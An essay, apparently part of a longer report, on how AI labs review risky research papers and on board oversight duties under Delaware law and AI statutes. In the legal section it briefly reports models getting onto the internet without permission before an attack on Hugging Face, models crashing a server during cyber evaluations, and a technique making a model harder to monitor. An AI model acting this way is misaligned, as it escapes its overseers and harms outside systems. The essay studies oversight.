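Even honest authors sometimes lack the information to judge the danger of publishing their work. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes a team that created a mousepox virus able to kill mice that normally resist the disease. Someone might have used the same technique to make smallpox more dangerous, but neither the researchers nor the journal's editors had access to the government's classified information about the spread of smallpox stocks.

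Staff then screen the paper, mostly by reading the abstract and skimming the rest. Experience in biology suggests that few papers would go further. Holtcamp reports that one team checked 3,444 progress summaries sent to the US National Institutes of Health and flagged 2.9 per cent. Another team flagged 1.6 per cent of 734 research registrations and, after a closer look, found none that anyone could readily use to harm the public. At a rate of 2.9 per cent, a lab with 300 papers a year would send about nine to a full review. AI researchers may write dangerous papers more often than biologists do, but Wasil and colleagues similarly guessed that, at the rate labs were publishing in 2023, three to ten decisions would need a full review, including decisions about sharing models.

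A panel with at least one member from each of the lab's technical safety, governance and security teams does the full review, perhaps within two weeks. Wasil and colleagues called this panel a Catastrophic Risk Review Board, but it is a staff body that advises the lab's leaders. They let each lab decide whether the panel's decisions would be binding. They also recognised that reviewers may be afraid to oppose a paper if they know the leaders are excited about it.

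An outside panel would have less to fear than internal reviewers. In their paper on ethics boards, Schuett and colleagues suggested that such a board could act like an institutional review board, which protects people who take part in experiments, but with a broader concern for safety. It could review a paper itself, check the staff's review or commission another one. But staff may take less care if they expect the board to catch their mistakes.

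Each extra reviewer also adds to the risk of a leak. Wasil and colleagues consider employees who each have a 99.5 per cent chance of keeping a secret, independently of one another. If 100 people know, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent, so the chance of a leak is about 39 per cent. (Their paper gives the chance of a leak as 60 per cent, apparently by swapping the two figures.) With 500 people, the chance of a leak rises to 92 per cent. For a panel of five it is only about 2.5 per cent, but a company-wide debate about a dangerous paper could cause the leak it was meant to prevent.

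After reading the paper, the panel has more choices than yes and no.

| Outcome | When it makes sense | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | The danger is small, or others already know the method | Nothing further |
| Redact | The finding is useful without its most dangerous details | A way to get the details to people who need them |
| Delay | Somebody can repair the weakness first | A date or event that ends the delay |
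| Share privately | A few identifiable people could use the finding to protect others | Agreements with them, and legal permission if they are abroad |
| Withhold | The finding would do serious harm in any form | A dated record of the reasons, and a date to reconsider |

The panel could let the hypothetical paper report that safety training can be removed cheaply, but have the researchers leave out the method and send it to other developers' safety teams. They might never be able to publish the method, because models that people have already downloaded would stay vulnerable.

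Authors need a way to challenge a refusal, because reviewers get blamed for letting a harmful paper through, while hardly anyone notices when they stop a good one. Wasil and colleagues would let a team seek an exemption by arguing that publication would do more good than harm, for example by helping safety research. They thought the review panel could decide such appeals, but this makes little sense if the same panel has just refused the paper. Someone senior who took no part in the refusal should hear the appeal.

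Researchers also worry that if they withhold a finding, someone else will get the credit. In the seventeenth century, Robert Hooke protected his claim to the law of springs by publishing it as an anagram, "ceiiinosssttuv". Wasil and colleagues suggested a modern equivalent, in which a lab puts a dated copy of the paper in a private encrypted store with a short statement of why it is withholding it. When another team publishes much the same finding, the lab publishes both documents. If no other team publishes the finding within a set time, the authors may publish anyway.

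They would still lose some citations to the other team, and someone would have to judge whether the two findings were similar enough. But the store also helps directors, because the statement records the company's reason for secrecy on the day of the decision, before anyone has complained about it.

Experts support the general idea of reviewing papers. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to judge 50 practices for labs trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, and 51 replied. Of these, 38 strongly agreed that labs should review the potential harms of their research internally before publishing it, 12 somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed.

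The figure of 50 out of 51 overstates the support. The researchers chose whom to invite, about half of those who replied worked at AI labs, and the statement was easy to agree with because it didn't specify who does the review or what happens after a refusal. The researchers also didn't ask whether directors should review papers. They did ask whether labs should have a board risk committee, and 30 of the 37 people who answered agreed.

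### The bird flu papers

The best-documented case of an expert panel reviewing dangerous papers comes from biology. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu behaves in people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*. H5N1 rarely infects people, but the World Health Organization put the death rate among those infected at 60 per cent, a figure that leaves out people who never see a doctor.

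The papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the US government had set up after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Its members had security clearances but could only give advice. In December 2011 all 23 voted to recommend that the journals publish the papers without key details, and that only researchers who needed those details should get them. The journals agreed, though they didn't have to. *Science* did so on the condition that the government produce a written plan for sharing the details with responsible scientists. In January, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

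The private channel never appeared, and experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February concluded that they could not devise one quickly. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reports that American and Dutch rules on exporting sensitive information were among the obstacles. The meeting led to a letter in which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication.

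The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider the revised papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some changes. The health secretary agreed on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought that the revised papers would not soon enable anyone to make a highly deadly virus that could spread through the air, and that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority thought that Fouchier's altered viruses did spread through the air and seemed as deadly as the original. They doubted that existing surveillance could soon make much use of the information.

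The panel voted 12 to 6 to recommend publication. Both sides had read the same manuscript and questioned the same scientists, but they disagreed about what the virus could do. When a panel divides like this, whoever makes the final decision should see the vote and the minority's reasons. Reporting only that the panel recommends publication would be accurate, but it would leave out that a third of the voters disagreed on a decision that involved a possible pandemic.

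New data partly explain why the board changed its mind. But nobody could carry out the redaction it had unanimously chosen in December. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that "they couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency wanted the job. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's findings in full, made a more serious charge in a leaked letter, accusing US officials of choosing the March agenda and speakers to bring about a reversal. Whether or not he was right, directors of an AI company are open to the same pressure whenever management decides who briefs them.

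Redaction can work if only a few people need the missing details. Wasil and colleagues describe scientists who found a new strain of a highly lethal nerve toxin. The scientists left its genetic sequence out of their first paper and shared it with colleagues so that they could quickly develop an antitoxin. Redaction is harder in flu surveillance, which depends on laboratories in many countries. An AI company should therefore write down who needs the details before deciding whether to redact a paper. It could send them to ten security teams under contract, but not to everybody who runs a downloaded model.

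Unlike the NSABB, companies employ the authors and can refuse them permission to publish. The US health department had no such power in 2005, when it asked a journal not to publish a paper on how terrorists could poison the milk supply. The journal published it, arguing that open research ultimately makes the public safer. Companies can't count on journals to stop a dangerous paper. Of 155 life-science journals that answered a survey Holtcamp cites, only 7.7 per cent had a written policy on research that people could misuse.

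### DeepMind's review of AlphaFold

DeepMind has described in unusual detail how it reviewed AlphaFold, its protein-structure system. According to *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), the company's Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks to examine projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine-learning researchers, ethicists, engineers and security experts.

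DeepMind also consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biosecurity and human rights. Their discussions suggested that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to do harm with proteins, because many practical obstacles would remain. DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, but the experts persuaded it to keep them and mark them clearly. The committee then endorsed several releases, including two papers in *Nature* with open code and a free database that later grew to more than 200 million structures.

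In this case, a safety review led the company to publish more than it had planned. But Kavukcuoglu and colleagues were describing a major success of their own employer, and they did not give an example of a paper the committee had stopped or describe any role for Alphabet's directors. A committee that approves every paper may be reviewing harmless work, or it may be a weak check.

A small mix-up at DeepMind shows why the reasons for such decisions should be in writing. Demis Hassabis, then the company's chief executive, told reporters in 2022 that it had been "careful" with viral proteins in response to the risk assessment. A spokesperson later explained that DeepMind had left viral proteins out for technical reasons, according to TIME's *Google’s AI Lab, DeepMind, Offers ‘Gift to Humanity’ with Protein Structure Solution*. A director who had heard only Hassabis's version would have wrongly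 believed that the risk assessment led to the exclusion.

DeepMind was less open with the next version, AlphaFold 3. *Nature* published the paper in 2024 without the code, and outsiders could use the system only through a website. According to Human Progress, the site did not let them predict how proteins would behave in the presence of potential drugs. DeepMind said the website balanced access for researchers against commercial interests. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, was using AlphaFold 3 to discover drugs.

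More than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter, according to the trade publication GEN. Critics complained that nobody could reproduce the results. DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months. It did so that year and also made the weights available for academic research.

DeepMind had also considered the biological risks. But in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024), Google DeepMind predicted that the system would help researchers prepare for pandemics and tackle neglected tropical diseases. Those benefits are a reason to share it widely, so commercial interests explain the limits on the website much better than safety concerns do.

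Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold free reportedly caused friction at Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*.

### Papers that help rivals or embarrass the company

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had made it harder to publish AI research. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" now. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI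 built its GPT models on it.

Companies ordinarily keep such ideas from competitors, and a six-month wait is mild compared with the secrecy in most industries. The scientists' other complaint is more troubling. Three former researchers said DeepMind was especially reluctant to publish papers that made Google's Gemini model look worse than others. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Protecting Google's own product doesn't easily explain that decision, though the company may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel with a rival.

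DeepMind disputed that it was burying research. It argued that the new rules tell researchers early which work they will be able to publish, so they don't waste effort. A person close to the company also told the Financial Times that DeepMind does not block papers about security flaws but gives the affected developers time to fix the flaws first.

When the security researcher Nicholas Carlini left DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025, he wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years, to the point where he could not do the work he thought most important. He wanted scientific papers to be free of both publicity and lawyers' hedging. This suggests that reviewers may also damage a paper by softening it until readers miss the point, and a count of blocked papers would not include that damage.

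DeepMind's publication rules may have led some researchers to leave, though pay or other working conditions may explain more of the departures. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind began losing more researchers to rivals at about the time it tightened the rules, and that analysts at the data company Zeki thought the rules might have made DeepMind less attractive. But a quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, which wrote in 2023 that it rarely published research on making AI more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. Researchers who cared mainly about publishing would have been unlikely to choose Anthropic.

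Other companies face similar complaints. In December 2025, WIRED cited four people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the damage AI could do to the economy. OpenAI answered that its economists do rigorous work, including on the disruption AI may cause. Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes, because they would need to see the papers the company decided not to publish.

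Employees may not feel free to describe these reviews publicly. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that DeepMind staff in London were objecting in November 2026 to legally binding limits on what they could say about the company. Critics said the contracts banned criticism for life. Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed new hires' contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The dispute is about speech in general, but it also affects paper reviews, because authors who believe they can never complain publicly about a refusal can only appeal inside the company.

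### Anthropic's redactions

A company can also redact someone else's report about it. Anthropic gave the outside evaluator METR access to internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

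This reason concerns both safety and competitive advantage. If faster AI research is dangerous, so is helping other developers speed up. But those developers are also Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic would have had a motive to hide the same evidence even if it thought there was no risk.

In Anthropic's favour, METR saw the evidence before the company removed it, and could tell readers how important the missing parts were. METR also published its conclusion, and separately criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. Anthropic therefore did not use its control over the evidence to suppress an awkward finding. Still, readers have to rely on METR's judgement about whether it or the August report was right.

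### Telling safety from advantage

Companies often cite competition and safety together as reasons for withholding details. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Both reasons may have been sincere, but a reader can't tell which details OpenAI would have published without competitors, and a director should be able to find out.

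Reviewers can start by asking who would get hurt if a paper were published, and how. This is easy to answer for the hypothetical paper on removing safety training, because criminals could follow its instructions the same day. The label "strategic" identifies no victim except Google. If a company can name only its competitors as people who would use the research, it is protecting its lead, unless it can also explain what dangerous thing those competitors would do.

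Directors can then check whether the restriction fits the danger. A company worried about weapons should restrict the parts of its work that help people make weapons. AlphaFold 3's website blocked work on potential drugs, and developing drugs was the business of DeepMind's sister company. DeepMind gave a commercial reason for that limit, although a safety argument is conceivable because drugs and poisons are related.

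It also helps to see whether the lab will share the finding with someone who can't profit from it. A lab that is truly worried about a dangerous method should be willing to show it to a government institute or an outside evaluator, as Anthropic did with METR. If it refuses even under a strict confidentiality agreement, it is probably worried about something else, although a fear of leaks could explain some refusals.

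When a company stops withholding a paper can also indicate why it withheld it. A company waiting for a flaw to be fixed can publish once the fix is ready. A company that fears misuse has little reason to stay silent once the method is public elsewhere. A fixed six-month delay for every strategic paper suits a company that wants a head start, since few dangers end after a set period. Computer security researchers also use fixed deadlines, but they do so to press the owner of faulty software to fix it quickly.

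The most useful test of whether a company is holding back unwelcome findings is to compare its publication decisions across several papers. Suppose that in one year a company's researchers write 20 papers comparing its model with a rival's, and the company's model wins in ten and loses in ten. The company publishes nine of the wins and three of the losses. All 20 papers use similar methods, so the losses can't be much more dangerous to publish than the wins. A single refusal would prove nothing, because that paper might have had its own weaknesses, but it would be very hard to explain this pattern by safety concerns.

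Companies could do all of this without giving up trade secrets. A lab could record "commercial" as its reason for withholding a paper and defend that choice. Labs would then find it harder to cite safety when a paper is merely inconvenient, so people would have more reason to believe them when they do cite it.

### Directors and individual papers

The best-known dispute between an AI company and one of its board members over a paper concerned work published outside the company. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, published *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels through the Georgetown University research centre where she worked. *Decoding Intentions* examined how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI, and contrasted the rush that followed OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot,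 Claude.

Sam Altman complained to Toner that the paper was harmful to OpenAI, particularly while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, the New York Times reported that November. He told colleagues that criticism from a director carries a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as an academic work. She later said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. The board dismissed Altman within weeks of the paper's publication, though it did not give the paper as its reason.

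Altman was right that readers take a director's criticism of a company more seriously than a stranger's. A director who plans to publish something about the company could reasonably warn colleagues and let them correct errors. But publication should not require management's approval, because executives would then control what their overseers may say about them.

No public record shows an AI company's board of directors approving, changing or blocking a specific research paper. Two OpenAI directors commented on drafts of the GPT-2 announcement, but their comments were not a board decision. DeepMind's committee was made up of staff rather than directors, and the NSABB advised a government. Boards may have made such decisions in private, since companies rarely publish board minutes.

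Directors don't need to review every dangerous paper. A panel of specialists will understand most of them better, and triggers like those for model releases could send the most dangerous to a board committee. The board has more to contribute when management wants to block a paper, because executives are tempted to exaggerate the dangers of research that embarrasses the organisation, whereas they are tempted to overlook the dangers of a model they are eager to launch.

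A board could ask for a quarterly list of papers that the company has refused, heavily altered or delayed, with the reason recorded at the time and the authors' reply. At a lab with nine full reviews a year, each list would have two or three entries from the panel, plus any papers managers had stopped on their own. If a paper shows that the company's model is less safe than a rival's, the directors should see it before anyone refuses it, because the executives who would otherwise decide have the most to lose from its publication.

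## What the law requires of directors, and who can enforce it

OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware, so it is mainly Delaware law that determines what their boards must do if a director finds that executives have buried an embarrassing paper or are about to launch a model that their own testers distrust. Delaware law gives directors great freedom in what they decide and makes them liable mostly for disloyalty, which includes not trying to find out what is going on in the company.

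### Care, loyalty and business judgment

Directors owe their company two fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, by reading the reports, asking questions and taking expert advice. A director who votes for a launch without opening the test results may breach this duty. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act for the company and not for themselves, so a director may breach it by voting for a launch because their own business is waiting to buy the model. Loyalty also requires good faith, and directors who deliberately neglect responsibilities they know they have breach the duty even if they gain nothing.

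Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors were informed, honest and trying to serve the company, even when their decision turns out badly. The court will not judge whether the decision was a good one unless a challenger rebuts that presumption, for instance by proving that most of the directors had a personal stake in it.

The rule covered the decision by directors of Block, Jack Dorsey's payments company, to buy the music service TIDAL from Jay-Z and its other owners for $306 million. The directors had learned that TIDAL was failing financially, losing major contracts and facing a criminal investigation, and that Dorsey was the only member of Block's management who wanted the deal. In 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery said the deal looked like "a terrible business decision", but explained that independent directors acting in good faith can make such a decision without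 any meaningful threat of liability.

Judges are reluctant to interfere with board decisions because they review them already knowing the outcome, and because directors who had to pay for every loss would avoid useful risks. Many companies' charters also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness alone, so directors mainly risk having to pay for disloyalty.

Under this freedom, a board that holds back a profitable model for three months gets the same protection as one that launches it after reading a worrying report. Even in an ordinary company, directors can reasonably conclude that a disaster would drive away customers and attract regulators, so a director who claims that the law compels a launch is usually wrong.

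The rule can also protect directors who dismiss a chief executive for resisting their oversight. In a 2026 case about the Demoulas family's supermarkets, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that three directors had rationally concluded that their chief executive's long resistance to oversight threatened the company, even though he had run the business well. OpenAI's directors had a similar complaint about Sam Altman in 2023. A court might well have upheld his dismissal, but it could not have stopped the staff from leaving.

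### Caremark, Blue Bell and Boeing

A board can also do harm by never discussing an issue. Delaware law therefore requires directors to oversee the company, which lawyers call the Caremark duty, after a health-care company.

Caremark paid doctors for consulting and research, and some of them referred patients to it. Federal law banned payments for referrals. The company eventually pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid out about $250 million, and its shareholders sued the directors. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, approved a settlement and thought it very unlikely that the directors had breached their duty. Caremark had a guide to lawful contracts, an internal audit plan and an ethics hotline, and lawyers had advised that its contracts were legal. In February 1993, 18 months before a grand jury indicted the company, an outside auditor had told a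 board committee that the company's controls had no material weaknesses.

The case ended well for the directors, but it is known for the standard it set. Directors must try in good faith to make sure that information about the company's compliance with the law reaches them, and they are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure to do so. *2024 Caremark Developments*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, quotes the courts' description of such a claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, but finds that judges have been more receptive in recent years.

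One reason for that change is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2019. The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off over a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*.

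Managers had received test reports of listeria in some plants, but the shareholders alleged that these never reached the board, which had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. The court let the lawsuit proceed, explaining that directors have great discretion over the kind of system they choose but must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to have a reasonable one at board level (quoted in Skadden, 2019). Blue Bell pointed out that it was subject to food-safety rules and inspections, but this did not help the directors, because a company can follow the rules on paper while its board hears nothing about contamination.

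Two years later the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss the subject, and let management decide what to tell directors. The court let most of the claims against the directors go ahead but dismissed those against Boeing's officers, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* explains. Neither the Blue Bell nor the Boeing ruling found that the directors had breached their duty, because at that stage a judge decides only whether the shareholders' allegations, if true, would be enough to support their claims.

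Boeing received $237.5 million in a settlement and set up a board committee on aerospace safety. It also promised to have at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety.

In January 2024 a panel blew off another Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, because workers had taken out four bolts and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and this time they lost. By then the board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its new committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. Boeing also had a system for reporting serious incidents to directors within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable.

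Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, accepted that directors had read about inexperienced workers, defective parts and employees who wrongly certified work as complete. The certification problem had shown no "meaningful improvement" by 2023. But because management was working on it, Zurn held that the reports were at most "yellow flags" and did not oblige the board to step in. The directors of 2021 had been exposed to liability because they had allegedly built almost no oversight system, whereas their successors had an elaborate one and did not have to prove that it worked.

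### Applying the test to an AI release

Suppose a company offers a model with strong hacking skills through its API. Criminals use it to shut down several hospitals, customers cancel their contracts, and a shareholder sues the directors for failing to oversee the launch. The claim could fail for any of several reasons.

The shareholder would argue that model safety is as central to this company as food safety was to Blue Bell. That argument is fairly easy to make if the company sells little except access to its models. It would be harder to make at Alphabet, whose directors also oversee search and advertising, although a model used by hundreds of millions of people is not a minor product there either.

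Identifying a law that the release broke is much harder. Zurn distinguished business risks, over which directors have wide discretion, from legal compliance, where they have none. Blue Bell and Boeing were subject to detailed safety regulations, whereas no American statute limits how well a commercial model may hack. However, California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If the company had promised in its framework to test its safeguards before launch and skipped the test, the shareholder could point to a breach of the law and not merely a bad decision. Shareholders would have fewer grounds for such a claim if the framework promised little.

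The directors would reply that they had an oversight system. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee receives briefings on major releases, and Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Unless such a committee existed only on paper, a court would probably reject the claim that the directors had never tried to set up oversight.

That would leave the argument that the directors saw a warning and consciously ignored it. The warning must also resemble what later went wrong. In OpenAI's case, a report in late May 2026 that models were getting onto the internet without permission would have been close enough to the July attack on Hugging Face, but a report about weak safeguards against biological weapons would not have been. There is no public evidence that the May warning reached OpenAI's directors, and directors cannot consciously ignore a warning they never received. Without such evidence,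 the shareholder would have to return to arguing that the reporting system was so poor that the board cannot have been trying.

Bad faith is a demanding standard in itself. Directors who skim a test report and miss an alarming result have been careless, perhaps grossly negligent, but even gross negligence does not amount to bad faith.

The hospitals' patients have no part in this lawsuit. The shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company, as Boeing's $237.5 million went to Boeing rather than the families of the dead. Harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it hurts the company through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. If a dangerous release made money and none of these followed, there might be nothing to recover. Directors may not deliberately break the law, even for profit, but a lawful release can still hurt many people.

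Finally, a board normally decides whether its company should sue anyone, including the board's own members. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board only if so many directors face a real risk of liability that the board cannot judge the matter fairly. The second Boeing case ended on this point.

A decision to publish a dangerous method would be even harder to challenge. Few laws restrict what an AI company may put in a paper, so courts would nearly always treat the decision as business judgment. The Caremark duty gives directors a good reason to set up the briefings and reporting lines a board needs, but courts will rarely use it to hold them liable for approving the wrong launch.

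### Three standards for the same launch

A company's legal form affects how much weight its directors should give to harm to outsiders. Suppose launching a model now would earn $300 million more than waiting three months, but engineers could use that time to remove a 1 per cent chance of a cyberattack. The attack would cost outsiders $50 billion and the company $2 billion. Launching now therefore has an expected cost of $500 million to outsiders and $20 million to the company.

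Directors of an ordinary company would compare the $300 million with the $20 million and, on those figures, launch. They could still wait, but they would need to justify the delay in terms of the company's own interests, for example if they thought the attack would damage the business in ways the estimate missed.

In a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, the $500 million counts too. The expected costs then exceed the gain, which favours waiting. But the law does not fix how much a dollar of harm to a stranger weighs against a dollar of profit. Delaware's statute protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no personal stake, and if the decision was not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Releasing and waiting would probably both meet that test. The statute also gives no right to sue over the balance to people who might be harmed by a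 release. Only shareholders can sue over it, and they need to hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

OpenAI's directors must disregard the $300 million when they decide safety and security issues. Clause 8 of the agreement with the California Attorney General requires the company's charter to make directors consider "only the Mission" on these issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain considers this requirement the most important concession that the two attorneys general obtained.

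The rule is strict, but following it does not always mean being cautious. Directors who thought only of humanity might still launch the new model now if hospitals could use it to fix their own security flaws and having it three months earlier were worth $600 million to the public.

Directors can also restate commercial reasons in terms of the mission. A director might argue that revenue pays for safety research, or that humanity would be worse off if a careless rival took the lead. Some directors surely believe this, and an outsider would find it very hard to prove that a director was really thinking about the share price. It would help if the board wrote down its reasons for each decision, particularly if it recorded what delay would have cost and why it disregarded that cost.

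Clause 8 applies to the company's board and to members of the Safety and Security Committee. It does not mention executives, who make most of the decisions, so it affects them only if the board makes them follow it. When two employees warned executives about poor monitoring, the executives cited the release schedule. A director would have trouble reconciling that answer with clause 8.

Not For Private Gain questions whether OpenAI kept to the rule in 2026. It cites the company's decision to resume cyber evaluations three days after the models crashed a server, and rumours that Astra used a technique that made it cheaper and smarter but harder to monitor. The resumption is the better evidence, because the account of the technique was only a rumour and a cheaper model can reach more people, which is at least arguably part of the mission.

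The agreement requires directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards to take yearly training on the duties they owe to each, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The training may help directors who are unsure when they must disregard profits, but the compliance officer is an odd choice to give it because they work for the business that the nonprofit is supposed to restrain.

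### The nonprofit's duties in Musk v. Altman

David Schizer, a former law school dean testifying for Musk's side, told the jury that directors of a nonprofit owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, he added that such a board may fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

Schizer thought that OpenAI had departed from customary nonprofit practice in several important ways. He criticised the alleged release of GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, as well as two financial deals, Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the 2025 reorganisation. In both deals, he said, the nonprofit gave up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return.

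His evidence has limits. Musk's lawyers paid him between $300,000 and $375,000, by his estimate, and he gave his opinions on the assumption that they would prove their version of the facts. He also spoke about customary practice, which a board can depart from without breaking the law.

Microsoft's lawyer, Randall Jackson, asked whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission, given that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion. Schizer answered that it could have had more. That is a fair reply about the value of the stake, but neither point settles whether the nonprofit's directors still had enough control over launches, because a charity can be very rich and still have very little say in what its subsidiary releases.

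The lawsuit did not undo the reorganisation. In September 2026, four months after Schizer testified, the nonprofit still controlled a public benefit corporation under the terms agreed with the two states, and Altman was still in charge. The sworn testimony, including Kolter's account of the two delays, may be the most useful part of the trial for anyone studying the board.

### Who can enforce what

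Legal duties matter much less if nobody is able and willing to enforce them. The bodies below have very different powers over a release.

| Who | What they can act on | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Directors' duties to the company | Sue, usually after the damage |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | OpenAI's charitable mission and the 2025 commitments | Demand information and go to court |
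| California, under SB 53 | Large developers' published frameworks and incident reports | Seek up to $1 million for a violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar duties under its RAISE Act | Seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |
| European Commission | Safety duties under the EU's AI Act | Fine a developer, or have a model restricted or withdrawn in the EU |
| US Commerce Department | Exports, including foreigners' access to a model | Bar that access |
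| Auditors under the White House accord | Internal controls at six companies | Report what they find |

Shareholders are unlikely to sue over a launch that was too early but made money. OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders, so Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). These beneficiaries depend on one elected official and a counterpart in California.

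Under California's agreement, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, so Rob Bonta could ask a judge to enforce clause 8. He would first have to learn about a breach, and outsiders would see little evidence that directors had made a decision for the wrong reasons. The agreement lets him hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine certain changes to the company's control, mission, share rights or location, but it does not mention paying for experts to examine a model. He and OpenAI could also agree in writing to end the agreement. The sceptic who told Fortune that OpenAI might seek looser terms also said that Altman seems quite effective at getting what he wants.

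The newer state laws rely on disclosure. Besides publishing their safety frameworks, developers covered by SB 53 must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's deadline is 72 hours. Neither law requires a company to get approval from the state or its own board before a launch. A $1 million penalty is tiny compared with the revenue from a leading model, but a public finding that a company broke its own safety promises could hurt it far more by damaging its reputation. Not For Private Gain notes that some people have accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety laws by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

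The European Union goes further. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The code asks signatories to assign oversight of the most serious risks to a supervisory body, such as a board committee. OpenAI gave that job to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can demand that it withdraw a model from the European market.

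The US Commerce Department acted faster than any of these in June 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the system that has emerged as licensing in practice. A government order like this overrides the board's decision, so outsiders can't use it to judge how well the board was doing its job. It can also serve purposes largely unrelated to the company's mission, such as keeping a technology out of foreign hands.

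External auditors are the newest check. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should measure.

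Caremark's auditor found no material weakness 18 months before the indictment, which is a reason not to expect too much from audits. But an auditor's written warning that a company is breaking its own safety framework is much closer to a red flag than a line in a routine briefing, and directors who received one and did nothing would face a greater risk of liability. The auditor would have to report to the board, because management could otherwise withhold the warning, as Blue Bell's managers allegedly did with the listeria test results.

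### Should the law require a safety committee?

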